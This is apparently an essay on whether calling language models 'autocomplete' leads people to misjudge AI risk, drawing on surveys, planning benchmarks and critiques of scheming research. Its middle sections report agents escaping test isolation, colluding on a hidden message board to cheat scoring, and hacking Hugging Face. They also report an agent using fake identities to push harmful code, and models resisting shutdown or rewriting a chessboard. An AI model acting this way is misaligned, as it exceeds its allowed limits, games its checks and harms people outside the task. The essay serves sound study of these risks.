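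Even with the full data, 327 respondents split almost evenly over whether models understand would let a conventional test reliably detect only differences in perceived risk of about 15 percentage points or more. The test would probably miss a difference of 5 points.

### Hints that point the other way

People who thought models could understand were more likely to see recent progress as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's (the correlation was 0.42). People who saw progress towards AGI were in turn more likely to think a catastrophe plausible. These two correlations don't establish that people who believe models understand are also more likely to think a catastrophe plausible. Two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if their squares add up to more than 1. Since 0.42 squared is about 0.18,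 the second correlation would have to exceed about 0.91, and correlations between survey opinions are usually far weaker than that.

Other results suggest a link in the opposite direction. Only 37% of the women in the sample agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 58% of the men. Yet 46% of the women thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 36% of the whole sample. These figures do not show that the same women held both views, since the worried women could have been mainly those who agreed that a model could understand language.

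Michael and colleagues also looked for sets of answers that tended to vary together. The strongest set combined the belief that models can understand with enthusiasm for making them larger, and fear of catastrophe was not among its main elements. That fear belonged to a set they called "deep learning pessimism", along with the view that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value. Some specialists may therefore fear a catastrophe because they have a low opinion of the technology, much as the 2021 parrot paper warned about systems that people trust too much. But the pattern is weak, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

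### Tools without goals

A smaller survey found the clearest link between a deflationary belief and low perceived risk, though the belief was about goals rather than understanding. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received answers from 111 who had postgraduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) These respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average rating in each profession for the five most relevant statements.

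| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

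(The paper's summary gives the last percentage as 78%.)

Field drew a network of these statements, linking two whenever their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. People who agreed with any of the top three statements tended to agree with the other two. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool" and the view expressed by the bottom two statements "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who held the tool view also wanted companies to build AGI sooner.

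These clusters are groups of statements, and people do not divide neatly between them. If 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both. Two of the five statements are themselves opinions about risk, so the worldviews are partly linked to perceived risk by definition. The remaining link is that people who expected AI to have no goals tended to think the risks were overstated.

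Even this evidence concerns future AI in general rather than language models in particular. One participant, when naming the top misconception about catastrophic risk, wrote that language models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. These two participants could agree completely about today's chatbots and still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

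Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21% of participants had a fair or good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Another 16% or so knew a little about it. Familiarity with the idea correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

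Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants' opinions hardly changed, but only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

The sample has other weaknesses. About nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not take part, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study. All nine published averages for the safety researchers are whole numbers divided by seven, so the table's safety column probably represents seven people.

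### Sceptics who expect powerful AI

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger, in April and May 2023. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, and two were specialists. Over eight weeks of reading and arguing, the typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31.

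By existential catastrophe, the researchers meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the discussions | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the discussions | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people at cognitive work in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
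| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find AI capable of things like copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants estimated how likely each result was and what they would then believe. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, a reduction of roughly 5%. So expectations for the next few years explained very little of the disagreement. (A surprising result could still move people further than this average suggests.)

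The sceptics were as sure as the worried group that AI would outperform people at most cognitive work this century, so their calm did not come from thinking AI would never be more than autocomplete. Rosenberg and colleagues identify disagreements about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. None of these is about whether a system understands language. The question about goals comes closest to a claim about mind, but a person could answer it from behaviour alone.

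General habits of thought mattered too. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants pointed out that less intelligent species had often gone extinct when a more intelligent one arrived. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those six said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

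People can also consider a catastrophe unlikely and still be quite concerned about it. One participant argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the project can't show how common any of these views are. It does show that people can see little risk of extinction without holding a deflationary view of AI.

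### Sentience, knowledge and worry among the public

Conversely, many members of the public want strict limits on AI without believing it has a mind. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) present the first results of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. They questioned 1,232 American adults in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023 and 1,099 in a supplementary survey that summer, choosing each sample to match the national population.

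In 2023, 10% of Americans said that ChatGPT was sentient, while 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Even if all of the 10% supported the ban, at least 53% of Americans, more than four-fifths of the ban's supporters, supported it without believing that ChatGPT was sentient. The comparison is imperfect because the ban concerns future systems, and someone might think that ChatGPT is not sentient but expect a smarter successor to be. People may also want a ban for reasons other than fear of losing control, such as protecting jobs.

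Americans attributed more mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021, and also felt more threatened by it. ChatGPT's release and the news coverage that followed could have raised both without either affecting the other. Anthis and colleagues excluded previous participants, so they cannot tell whether the people who began to see a mind in AI were the same people who began to feel threatened.

Knowing more about AI could make people more or less worried, depending on what they know. In Field's survey, the most concerned specialists knew slightly less than others about established machine-learning methods, but more about safety theory. A survey that combined both kinds of knowledge into one score might show no relationship with worry. A short explanation can also improve people's opinion of language models, as the video about next-word prediction did in Chen and colleagues' study.

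### How other differences could create or hide a link

If a future survey finds that people who deny that models understand see less risk, their profession might explain both opinions. Suppose the survey includes 100 linguists and 100 AI safety researchers. Most of the linguists deny that models understand, most of the safety researchers think they do, and the safety researchers see more risk on average. The survey could then link denying understanding to seeing less risk, even if opinions about understanding make no difference to perceived risk within each profession.

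| Consider a catastrophe plausible | Think models understand | Think they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Linguists | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Safety researchers | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Everyone | 52 of 100 (52%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

The bottom row shows a gap of 24 points, although persuading a linguist that models understand would not make her more worried. To avoid mistaking such a gap for an effect of belief, researchers have to compare people within the same profession. Differences between countries could also produce a misleading gap. In the NLP survey, 61% of respondents in the United States thought a text-only model could understand, against 31% in Europe. Anthis and colleagues also found many differences of opinion by age and gender, so those matter too.

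Political views could hide a link between denying understanding and seeing less risk, instead of creating one. Someone who distrusts technology companies may dismiss claims that models understand as a sales pitch and still expect the companies' products to do great harm. Michael and colleagues found hints of this pattern. Researchers who thought private firms had too much influence also tended to think the field focused too much on making models bigger, and those who thought that were less likely to believe that models could understand. If enough people reason this way, those who deny understanding could be more worried overall, even if "it's only a parrot" reassures some people who hear it.

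Some answers may reflect loyalty more than belief. Michael and his co-authors suspect that respondents sometimes agreed with a statement because they identified with a camp, or rejected it because they disliked one. There is related evidence from the forecasting project, where one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and his co-authors think this was mainly because people trust their peers' judgement, and would take such a change as a sign that something important had come to light.

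Seeing little risk from AI could also lead people to deny that models understand, the reverse of what critics of deflationary language assume. Someone who already finds talk of extinction ridiculous may take up the phrase "just autocomplete" as a handy reply. Asking the same people about both understanding and risk several times would show which opinion tends to change first. It would not prove that one causes the other, because something else, such as a new job at an AI company, could change both.

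### What the questions take for granted

The wording of a risk question can determine whether the results show a sceptic's view. Some respondents to the NLP survey objected that an AI system does not make decisions, since people choose its training data and where to use it. Someone who thinks this might reject a statement about "decisions made by AI" and still expect people to cause a disaster with AI. Other respondents said they would have agreed if the statement had used a less extreme comparison than nuclear war. Respondents also had different events in mind. Some thought nobody would ever let an AI launch missiles, while others imagined an AI making a small error during an international crisis, which would not require the AI to intend anything.

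The word "understand" causes similar trouble. Michael and his co-authors left it undefined and told respondents to use it as they thought the field should. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, distinguishes premises about definitions from premises about facts, causes and values. Two researchers may disagree about whether a model understands because they define the word differently, yet predict the same behaviour from it. In that case there is no reason to expect their views on risk to differ.

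The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a survey by the research group AI Impacts after reading the questions. In that survey, 2,778 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and half put it at 5% or more. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich complained that many questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. For some, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task.

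That assumption would remove much of the effect a deflationary belief could have. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will ever build such machines, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. Her overall estimate of catastrophe by this route is 2%. A colleague who is certain that someone will build them, and agrees about the 20%, has an overall estimate of 20%. If both were asked to assume that the machines exist, they would both answer 20%, and the results would not show their disagreement.

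Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organisations in the effective altruism movement, which has campaigned on existential risk. Katja Grace, who led the research, answered that it is worth knowing whether AI researchers consider the risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. This is a fair defence of asking the question, but it does not answer Dietterich's further point that most respondents probably guessed quickly instead of analysing the risk carefully.

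About 20,000 researchers received invitations, and roughly one in seven answered. Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrot paper and warns about autonomous agents, did not. She told Scientific American that she generally ignores requests for extra work from strangers, and that such surveys may attract junior people and those keen to be heard. She also criticised the survey for omitting the main AI ethics conferences, including the one where she and her colleagues had presented the parrot paper. Many people who deny that models understand but still consider them dangerous probably attend those conferences, so omitting them could make denial and low concern appear to go together more often than they do.

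## Have the descriptions led people to underestimate agents?

Surveys can show what people believe about language models, but not whether the belief misled them. For that, we have to compare what people expected of the models with what the models later did. Piper, Aaronson and Lin suspect that phrases like "just autocomplete" make people expect too little. To establish this, they would have to show three things:

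1. People who accepted the description predicted that models could not do something.
2. Their predictions were too low.
3. The description was the reason, and they would have predicted more without it.

A low prediction can also be harmless, so it is a further question whether anyone took less care because of one.

### Predictions about planning

The best-documented predictions are about planning, or finding a series of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal, which agents need to do for any long task. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) called language models "n-gram models on steroids", after an older technique that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words. He argued that nothing in how people train or use the models suggests they can reason in a principled way. In his view, they reconstruct plausible answers from their training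 data, which he calls approximate retrieval.

Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, tested whether GPT-4 could plan. It solved about 30% of his group's problems in Blocks World, a toy setting in which a planner has to restack blocks. The researchers then replaced the names of the actions and objects with unfamiliar ones. This makes no difference to ordinary planning software, but GPT-4's score fell sharply, which suggested that it had relied on familiar wording. In a footnote, Kambhampati joked that if GPT-4 ever went rogue, people could stop it with a simple planning problem.

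In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave newer models a much harder version of this test. They created 360 new tasks in eight settings, including some Blocks World tasks with hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table shows how many tasks each system solved.

| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
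|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a specialised planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised familiar puzzles despite the disguised names, but only in four of the eight settings. In the other four, it solved 134 tasks with disguised names and 141 with ordinary ones, so remembering old puzzles can't explain most of its success.

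Kambhampati's conclusion about GPT-4 was reasonable, since his own tests supported it. But his broader argument, which inferred what language models can do from how developers train them, gave the wrong impression of what later models would be able to do. He could reply that he was describing a different kind of system, since Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 improved so much probably because OpenAI trained it specifically on problems that require reasoning. If so, his description stopped applying when training changed, and readers who kept applying it to anything called a language model would have misjudged the newer ones.

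The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2023) wrote on Twitter that language models which produce text token by token have very limited planning abilities, and predicted that this "will not be fixed by making them bigger" or training them on more data. Later models of this type plan far better, but companies also changed how they train them, so the results do not show that size and data alone would have been enough. According to Columbia Engineering, LeCun has also said that current models cannot interact meaningfully with the physical world, a claim that tests with imaginary blocks do not address.

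LeCun based a warning on the same feature of language models. PPC Land reports that in a September 2025 seminar he called models of this type "doomed" and "not controllable". He inferred from this feature both that they would plan badly and that people could not fully control them. Someone who accepted his whole argument would have had little reason to leave an agent unsupervised.

### Claims that held up, and other grounds for doubt

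In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and several colleagues also recommended having language models suggest plans and separate, reliable software check them. This recommendation has held up better than the claim that models can't plan. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compared models working alone with a method built around PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. GPT-5.4 did much better with the method, solving every problem in three of four sets and over 90% in the fourth. GPT-5-mini's average rose from 77% to 92%. However, Gemini-3-flash scored about 97% either way, so some models no longer need the help on these problems.

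Other doubts do not depend on the idea that models only predict text. Corrêa and colleagues note that the specialised planners typically solve tasks within seconds on one ordinary processor core, whereas language models need huge amounts of hardware and energy. The models' plans are also not guaranteed to be valid, and specialised planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan. A company could reject language models for scheduling its lorries for these reasons and still think highly of their abilities.

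Reliability is another reason for doubt. An article in Communications of the ACM discusses Apple's tests on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one disc at a time. Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc version. The shortest solutions take 127 moves for seven discs and 255 for eight. If Claude made independent errors at a constant rate per move, an 80% success rate with seven discs would imply about 64% with eight. The fall to almost zero suggests another cause, such as the model abandoning the method or running out of room for its answer.

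An unreliable system can still be dangerous. A customer wants an agent to succeed nearly every time, but an attacker can keep trying and may need only one success. Sceptics who concentrate on reliability may therefore underestimate the threat, even if they are right about an agent's shortcomings as a product.

Some people accept the parrot description without predicting that agents will fail. In February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Salvaggio wrote of the parrot description that "the frame holds", but he also told readers to expect "true advances" in the models. The dangers he described were mainly bad code and wrongly denied benefits, rather than attacks on other companies.

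### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Few of these claims included a number, so it is hard to say how wrong they were. Forecasters do give numbers, and in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating AI progress. On one coding benchmark, the median forecast was 14%, while the score reached 33%. This is a large miss, but one benchmark is a poor measure of general progress.

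The institute's results also don't show why the experts' forecasts were too low. Some experts may have thought of models as autocomplete. Others may have expected slow progress for the reasons the institute's sceptics gave in 2023, such as a general belief that the world changes slowly. To link the low forecasts to the autocomplete description, the institute would have to compare the forecasts of experts who accept that description with those of equally knowledgeable experts who don't.

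People who expect very powerful AI soon have made the opposite error. AI Futures, a group that published a scenario of rapid progress through 2027, later compared it with events and found that progress had been slower than the scenario predicted. If a wrong forecast were enough to discredit the view of AI behind it, this result would count against the idea that AI is about to transform the world. Both sides may simply have misjudged the speed of a technology that is hard to predict.

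### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's investigation of what went wrong. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to exchange messages, got online, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face.

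*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an independent investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

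The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Most agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but wrongly expected the scoring software to reject it. Greenblatt and his fellow investigators examined the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked in order to trick it.

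Some agents declined to take part, and one group rejected a proposal to email the owner of a dataset. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

These events are strong evidence against any prediction that a system producing one token at a time cannot sustain a complicated task. The agents divided the work and built on one another's discoveries over several days. They weren't especially good planners, though. They got in one another's way, and the attack did not improve their scores.

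Willison (2026) quotes the security specialist Thomas Ptacek, who said the attack was surprising only to people who assumed that OpenAI had better barriers. Ptacek believed, but did not test, that a freely available model from 2025 could have broken out of a test environment in the same way with suitable software around it. If he is right, the people who were surprised overestimated the company and did not necessarily underestimate the model.

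### The British tests

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem on a smaller scale. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to its *Incident Report*. The number of Mythos 5 runs in the table's third column is derived from AISI's totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
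|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent created false identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

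AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. It had also made mistakes, and in some runs the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the intended limits. But AISI says this does not fully explain what happened, because agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is still unsure how far the agents treated the situation as fiction.

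The table suggests that the model mattered as well as the setup. If the five other models had behaved like Mythos 5, about nine of their 44 runs would have included an unsanctioned action, but none did. However, the runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The other models may also have been less capable rather than more inclined to respect the limits.

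### How people described the same events

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described OpenAI's agents as a civilization. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) explains part of the appeal. The agents exchanged messages in English, so their message board looked eerily like people talking. Olson's *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects that the description diverts attention from human failures at OpenAI. Olson considers inadequate safeguards the real danger.

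Many critics of the industry made the same objection. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told an interviewer that the company had neglected basic engineering. In comments published by the AI Now Institute, where she works, she said that crediting the models with intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look unstoppable. Similarly, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that talk of a model "going rogue" moves the blame from the company to the model.

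On Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio also blames OpenAI, which had switched off safety mechanisms for the test. He argues that anyone who trains a model to find security weaknesses should expect it to find them and prepare for that. He thinks imagining that such a system has a mind makes it "much scarier than what it is", but he still considers its behaviour worth worrying about. Here, the deflationary description supports a call for more care.

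Others put more weight on what the agents had in common. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote the 2021 paper) says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, replies in effect that this explanation is incomplete, because agents from several developers took routes their operators had not authorised, even though the companies have enormous financial incentives to prevent it. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out, other companies had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. He says nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these incidents.

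The companies' explanations combine both views. OpenAI first stressed that its models had no malicious intent and were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). A month later it called the attack a "warning shot" and blamed both the models' behaviour and its own missing safeguards. For example, it found that training had reinforced complex forms of cheating, and that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Scientific American that the field needs stronger shared standards for building and securing tests.

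These explanations are largely compatible, since a badly designed test can expose a tendency that training created. Whether to fix the test or the tendency first is a practical question that does not depend on whether the agents intended anything. METR also asked about causes without settling the question of intent. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to look for the "motives" behind such behaviour, a word METR put in quotation marks, and for how training produced them.

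The journalist Casey Newton saw more complacency in the public response. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, he describes replies to his Bluesky posts about the agents. Some called the attack a marketing stunt, while others objected that a statistical system has no intent or is not sentient. Newton considers such replies "invitations to stop thinking about AI". He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

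Newton's examples are weak evidence that the descriptions have led people to underestimate agents. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* points out that he is reacting to a handful of users, though it also finds the evidence of a serious breach convincing. One user told Newton that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action". Newton presents this as an argument that there is nothing to worry about, but the part he quotes is only about intent. Khlaaf also denies that the models had any intent, yet she is demanding better safeguards.

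After the attack, Farrell and Shalizi called agents "far more than stochastic parrots and much stranger than machine gods". They explain agents in terms of stories and role-play, which is still fairly deflationary, but they end by suggesting that we pray to survive.

### Whether anyone took less care

OpenAI took too little care. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents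 entered Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI says it reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do, and that it relied on barriers it had already tested. Neither explanation involves deflationary language. A company that considered its models mere autocomplete would have had little reason to test whether they could hack.

AISI comes closer to describing an underestimate. It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It also had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend. AISI could have done both without believing that a model only predicts text.

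There seems to be no documented case of a developer, regulator or user taking less care because of a deflationary description. The Bluesky users expressed opinions, and nothing suggests any of them was responsible for an agent. The judiciary of England and Wales instead used a mechanistic description as a warning in its 2023 guidance.

The absence of a documented case is only weak evidence that the descriptions do no harm. Incident reports cover which safeguards were missing, but seldom how the people in charge thought about the technology. METR and Redwood Research had agreed with OpenAI to leave the effectiveness of its safeguards out of their investigation. A regulator that never drafted a rule because it thought of agents as autocomplete might leave no record. Internal risk assessments would be better evidence. If an assessor waived monitoring because a model "only predicts text", that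 would show that the description can make people less careful, though not how often it does.

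## What goes wrong when models are described as minds

People can also err in the opposite direction, by crediting language models with understanding, feelings or intentions that nobody has shown them to have. The harm this causes is part of the case for deflationary language. Lin describes two symmetrical errors: treating fluent answers as proof of a mind, and treating next-token prediction as proof that a model has no access to meaning.

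### A neural network made of goats

Even specialists may be too quick to see minds in models. *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026), by Adrian de Wynter of Microsoft and the University of York, surveyed more than 300 research papers from the previous two years. IBM (2026) reports that 57% of the papers assumed from the start that language models have human-like traits. Of those that set out to study such traits, 77% concluded that the models had them.

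IBM suggests that the assumption produced the conclusion, but these percentages can't show that. Depending on how a paper defines the traits, models may have some of them, and researchers tend to publish positive findings more readily than negative ones. A better test would compare the conclusions of papers that made the assumption with those of papers that didn't.

To make his point, de Wynter built a tiny neural network in Age of Empires II, a strategy game from 1999. A goat on grass represents 0 and a goat on a bridge represents 1. The goats move along walled lanes to a logic gate, which turns two inputs into one output by a fixed rule. The game then replaces those goats with a new one on the output lane. De Wynter's basic gate, NAND, outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. NAND gates can be combined to make any other logic circuit.

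He also made a perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*, the perceptron consists of two XNOR gates and an AND gate. In such a design, each XNOR gate usually checks whether an input matches a weight set by training, and the AND gate outputs 1 only if both match. De Wynter proved that an idealised version of the game could carry out any computation a computer can, so in theory it could run a language model using goats.

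The model would answer prompts exactly as before, but people would probably be less inclined to say that it understood them. Anyone who credits a chatbot with understanding because of its answers must therefore credit the goats with it too, or explain why the two cases differ. De Wynter asks researchers to specify how they will measure a trait, and to start by assuming that language models are not unique in having it. He applies the same standard to sceptics, because assuming that a trait is absent also leads to circular or uninformative results.

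The title invites a stronger conclusion, that goats obviously understand nothing and so language models don't either. Ted Chiang made a similar argument in the *Atlantic* in June 2026, comparing the idea of a conscious language model to that of a conscious Microsoft Word document. A reader commenting on Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) used quotations to argue the opposite, that if a program is conscious, it shouldn't matter what it runs on or how slowly. Functionalist philosophers think the right organisation is enough for consciousness, while John Searle held that it also depends on the physical material. The goat example makes the functionalist answer seem absurd but doesn't show that it is wrong.

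Deflationary descriptions settle even less about how a model will behave. If goats carried out the computations of an agent with access to someone's files, the agent could still issue the same command to delete them, but it would run so slowly that anyone watching would have plenty of time to stop it.

### Lessons from research on apes

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers tried to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and produced "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. He found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs. Nim may also have just kept signing until he got what he wanted; one of his "sentences" was 16 signs begging for an orange.

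In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues find similar faults in research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They work at AISI, the British institute whose agents later broke the limits of its own cybersecurity exercise.

| Fault | In research on apes | In research on AI scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on anecdotes | Researchers publicised the most impressive signs | GPT-4 reportedly deceived a worker hired through TaskRabbit, but a researcher had suggested the site and done the browsing |
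| Missing hypotheses or comparisons | Nobody calculated how often apt signs would occur by chance | A chess study counted some unexpected moves as hacking, though they may just have been bad moves |
| Unclear theory | Researchers expected to recognise language when they saw it | Tests give models conflicting goals without establishing what would count as scheming |
| Exaggerated interpretation | Trainers took requests for food as sentences | One paper uses the word "pretending" 137 times about a model with no single identity of its own |

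In some experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a set of maths problems and also to shut itself down. If it keeps working, they may report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues propose a harmless equivalent, in which a model must recommend one dessert but is told that another is better. Nobody would consider the model a threat to humanity for wavering between desserts. Running both versions would show how much of the alarming result comes from the shutdown scenario.

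The researchers who tested whether a model would conceal insider trading have a partial answer to their critics, because they said they were offering an "existence proof", not estimating how often such behaviour occurs. Their test shows that a model can produce the behaviour, and an attacker could recreate the conditions, but it is not enough to predict what models will do in ordinary use.

Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments on scheming because they take the risk seriously. They do not claim that scheming is unlikely, and they accept some of the evidence, including the finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the chessboard in 74% of games.

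Part of their criticism does not apply to the incidents of 2026, because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and AISI counted its agents' unsanctioned actions instead of relying on one striking transcript. But neither exercise was a controlled test of scheming.

### Over-reliance, attachment and misplaced blame

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* lists 21 concerns about treating AI as human-like. The evidence for them varies widely, and even the experiments often tested something other than human-like descriptions.

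The best evidence on over-reliance comes from three experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 people. Participants could consult an AI assistant while solving puzzles designed to tempt them into wrong answers. When the assistant's advice was faulty, they did worse than people without an assistant. Consulting it also made them more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers. The experiments show that people accept bad advice from AI, but Shaw and Nave didn't vary how human-like the assistant seemed.

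Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feeling were slightly less likely to. Chen and colleagues found a similar link between ratings of cognitive ability and reliance. These are correlations, but they suggest that believing a chatbot is competent matters more for over-reliance than believing it can feel.

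Attributing feelings to a model matters more for attachment. Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 Reddit posts about mental health by users of the companion chatbot Replika. Some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot and put its supposed needs before their own. The posts show that such attachments occur, but not how often. In a study of 1,131 Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively. Lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, so this doesn't show that chatbot use lowered their well-being.

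De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments on companion apps that responded to a user's goodbye with manipulative messages designed to prolong the conversation. One app, Flourish, did not do this, so companies can evidently build companions without such messages. The experiments concern how a product behaves, and a user could feel guilty about leaving even after reading an accurate description of how the app works.

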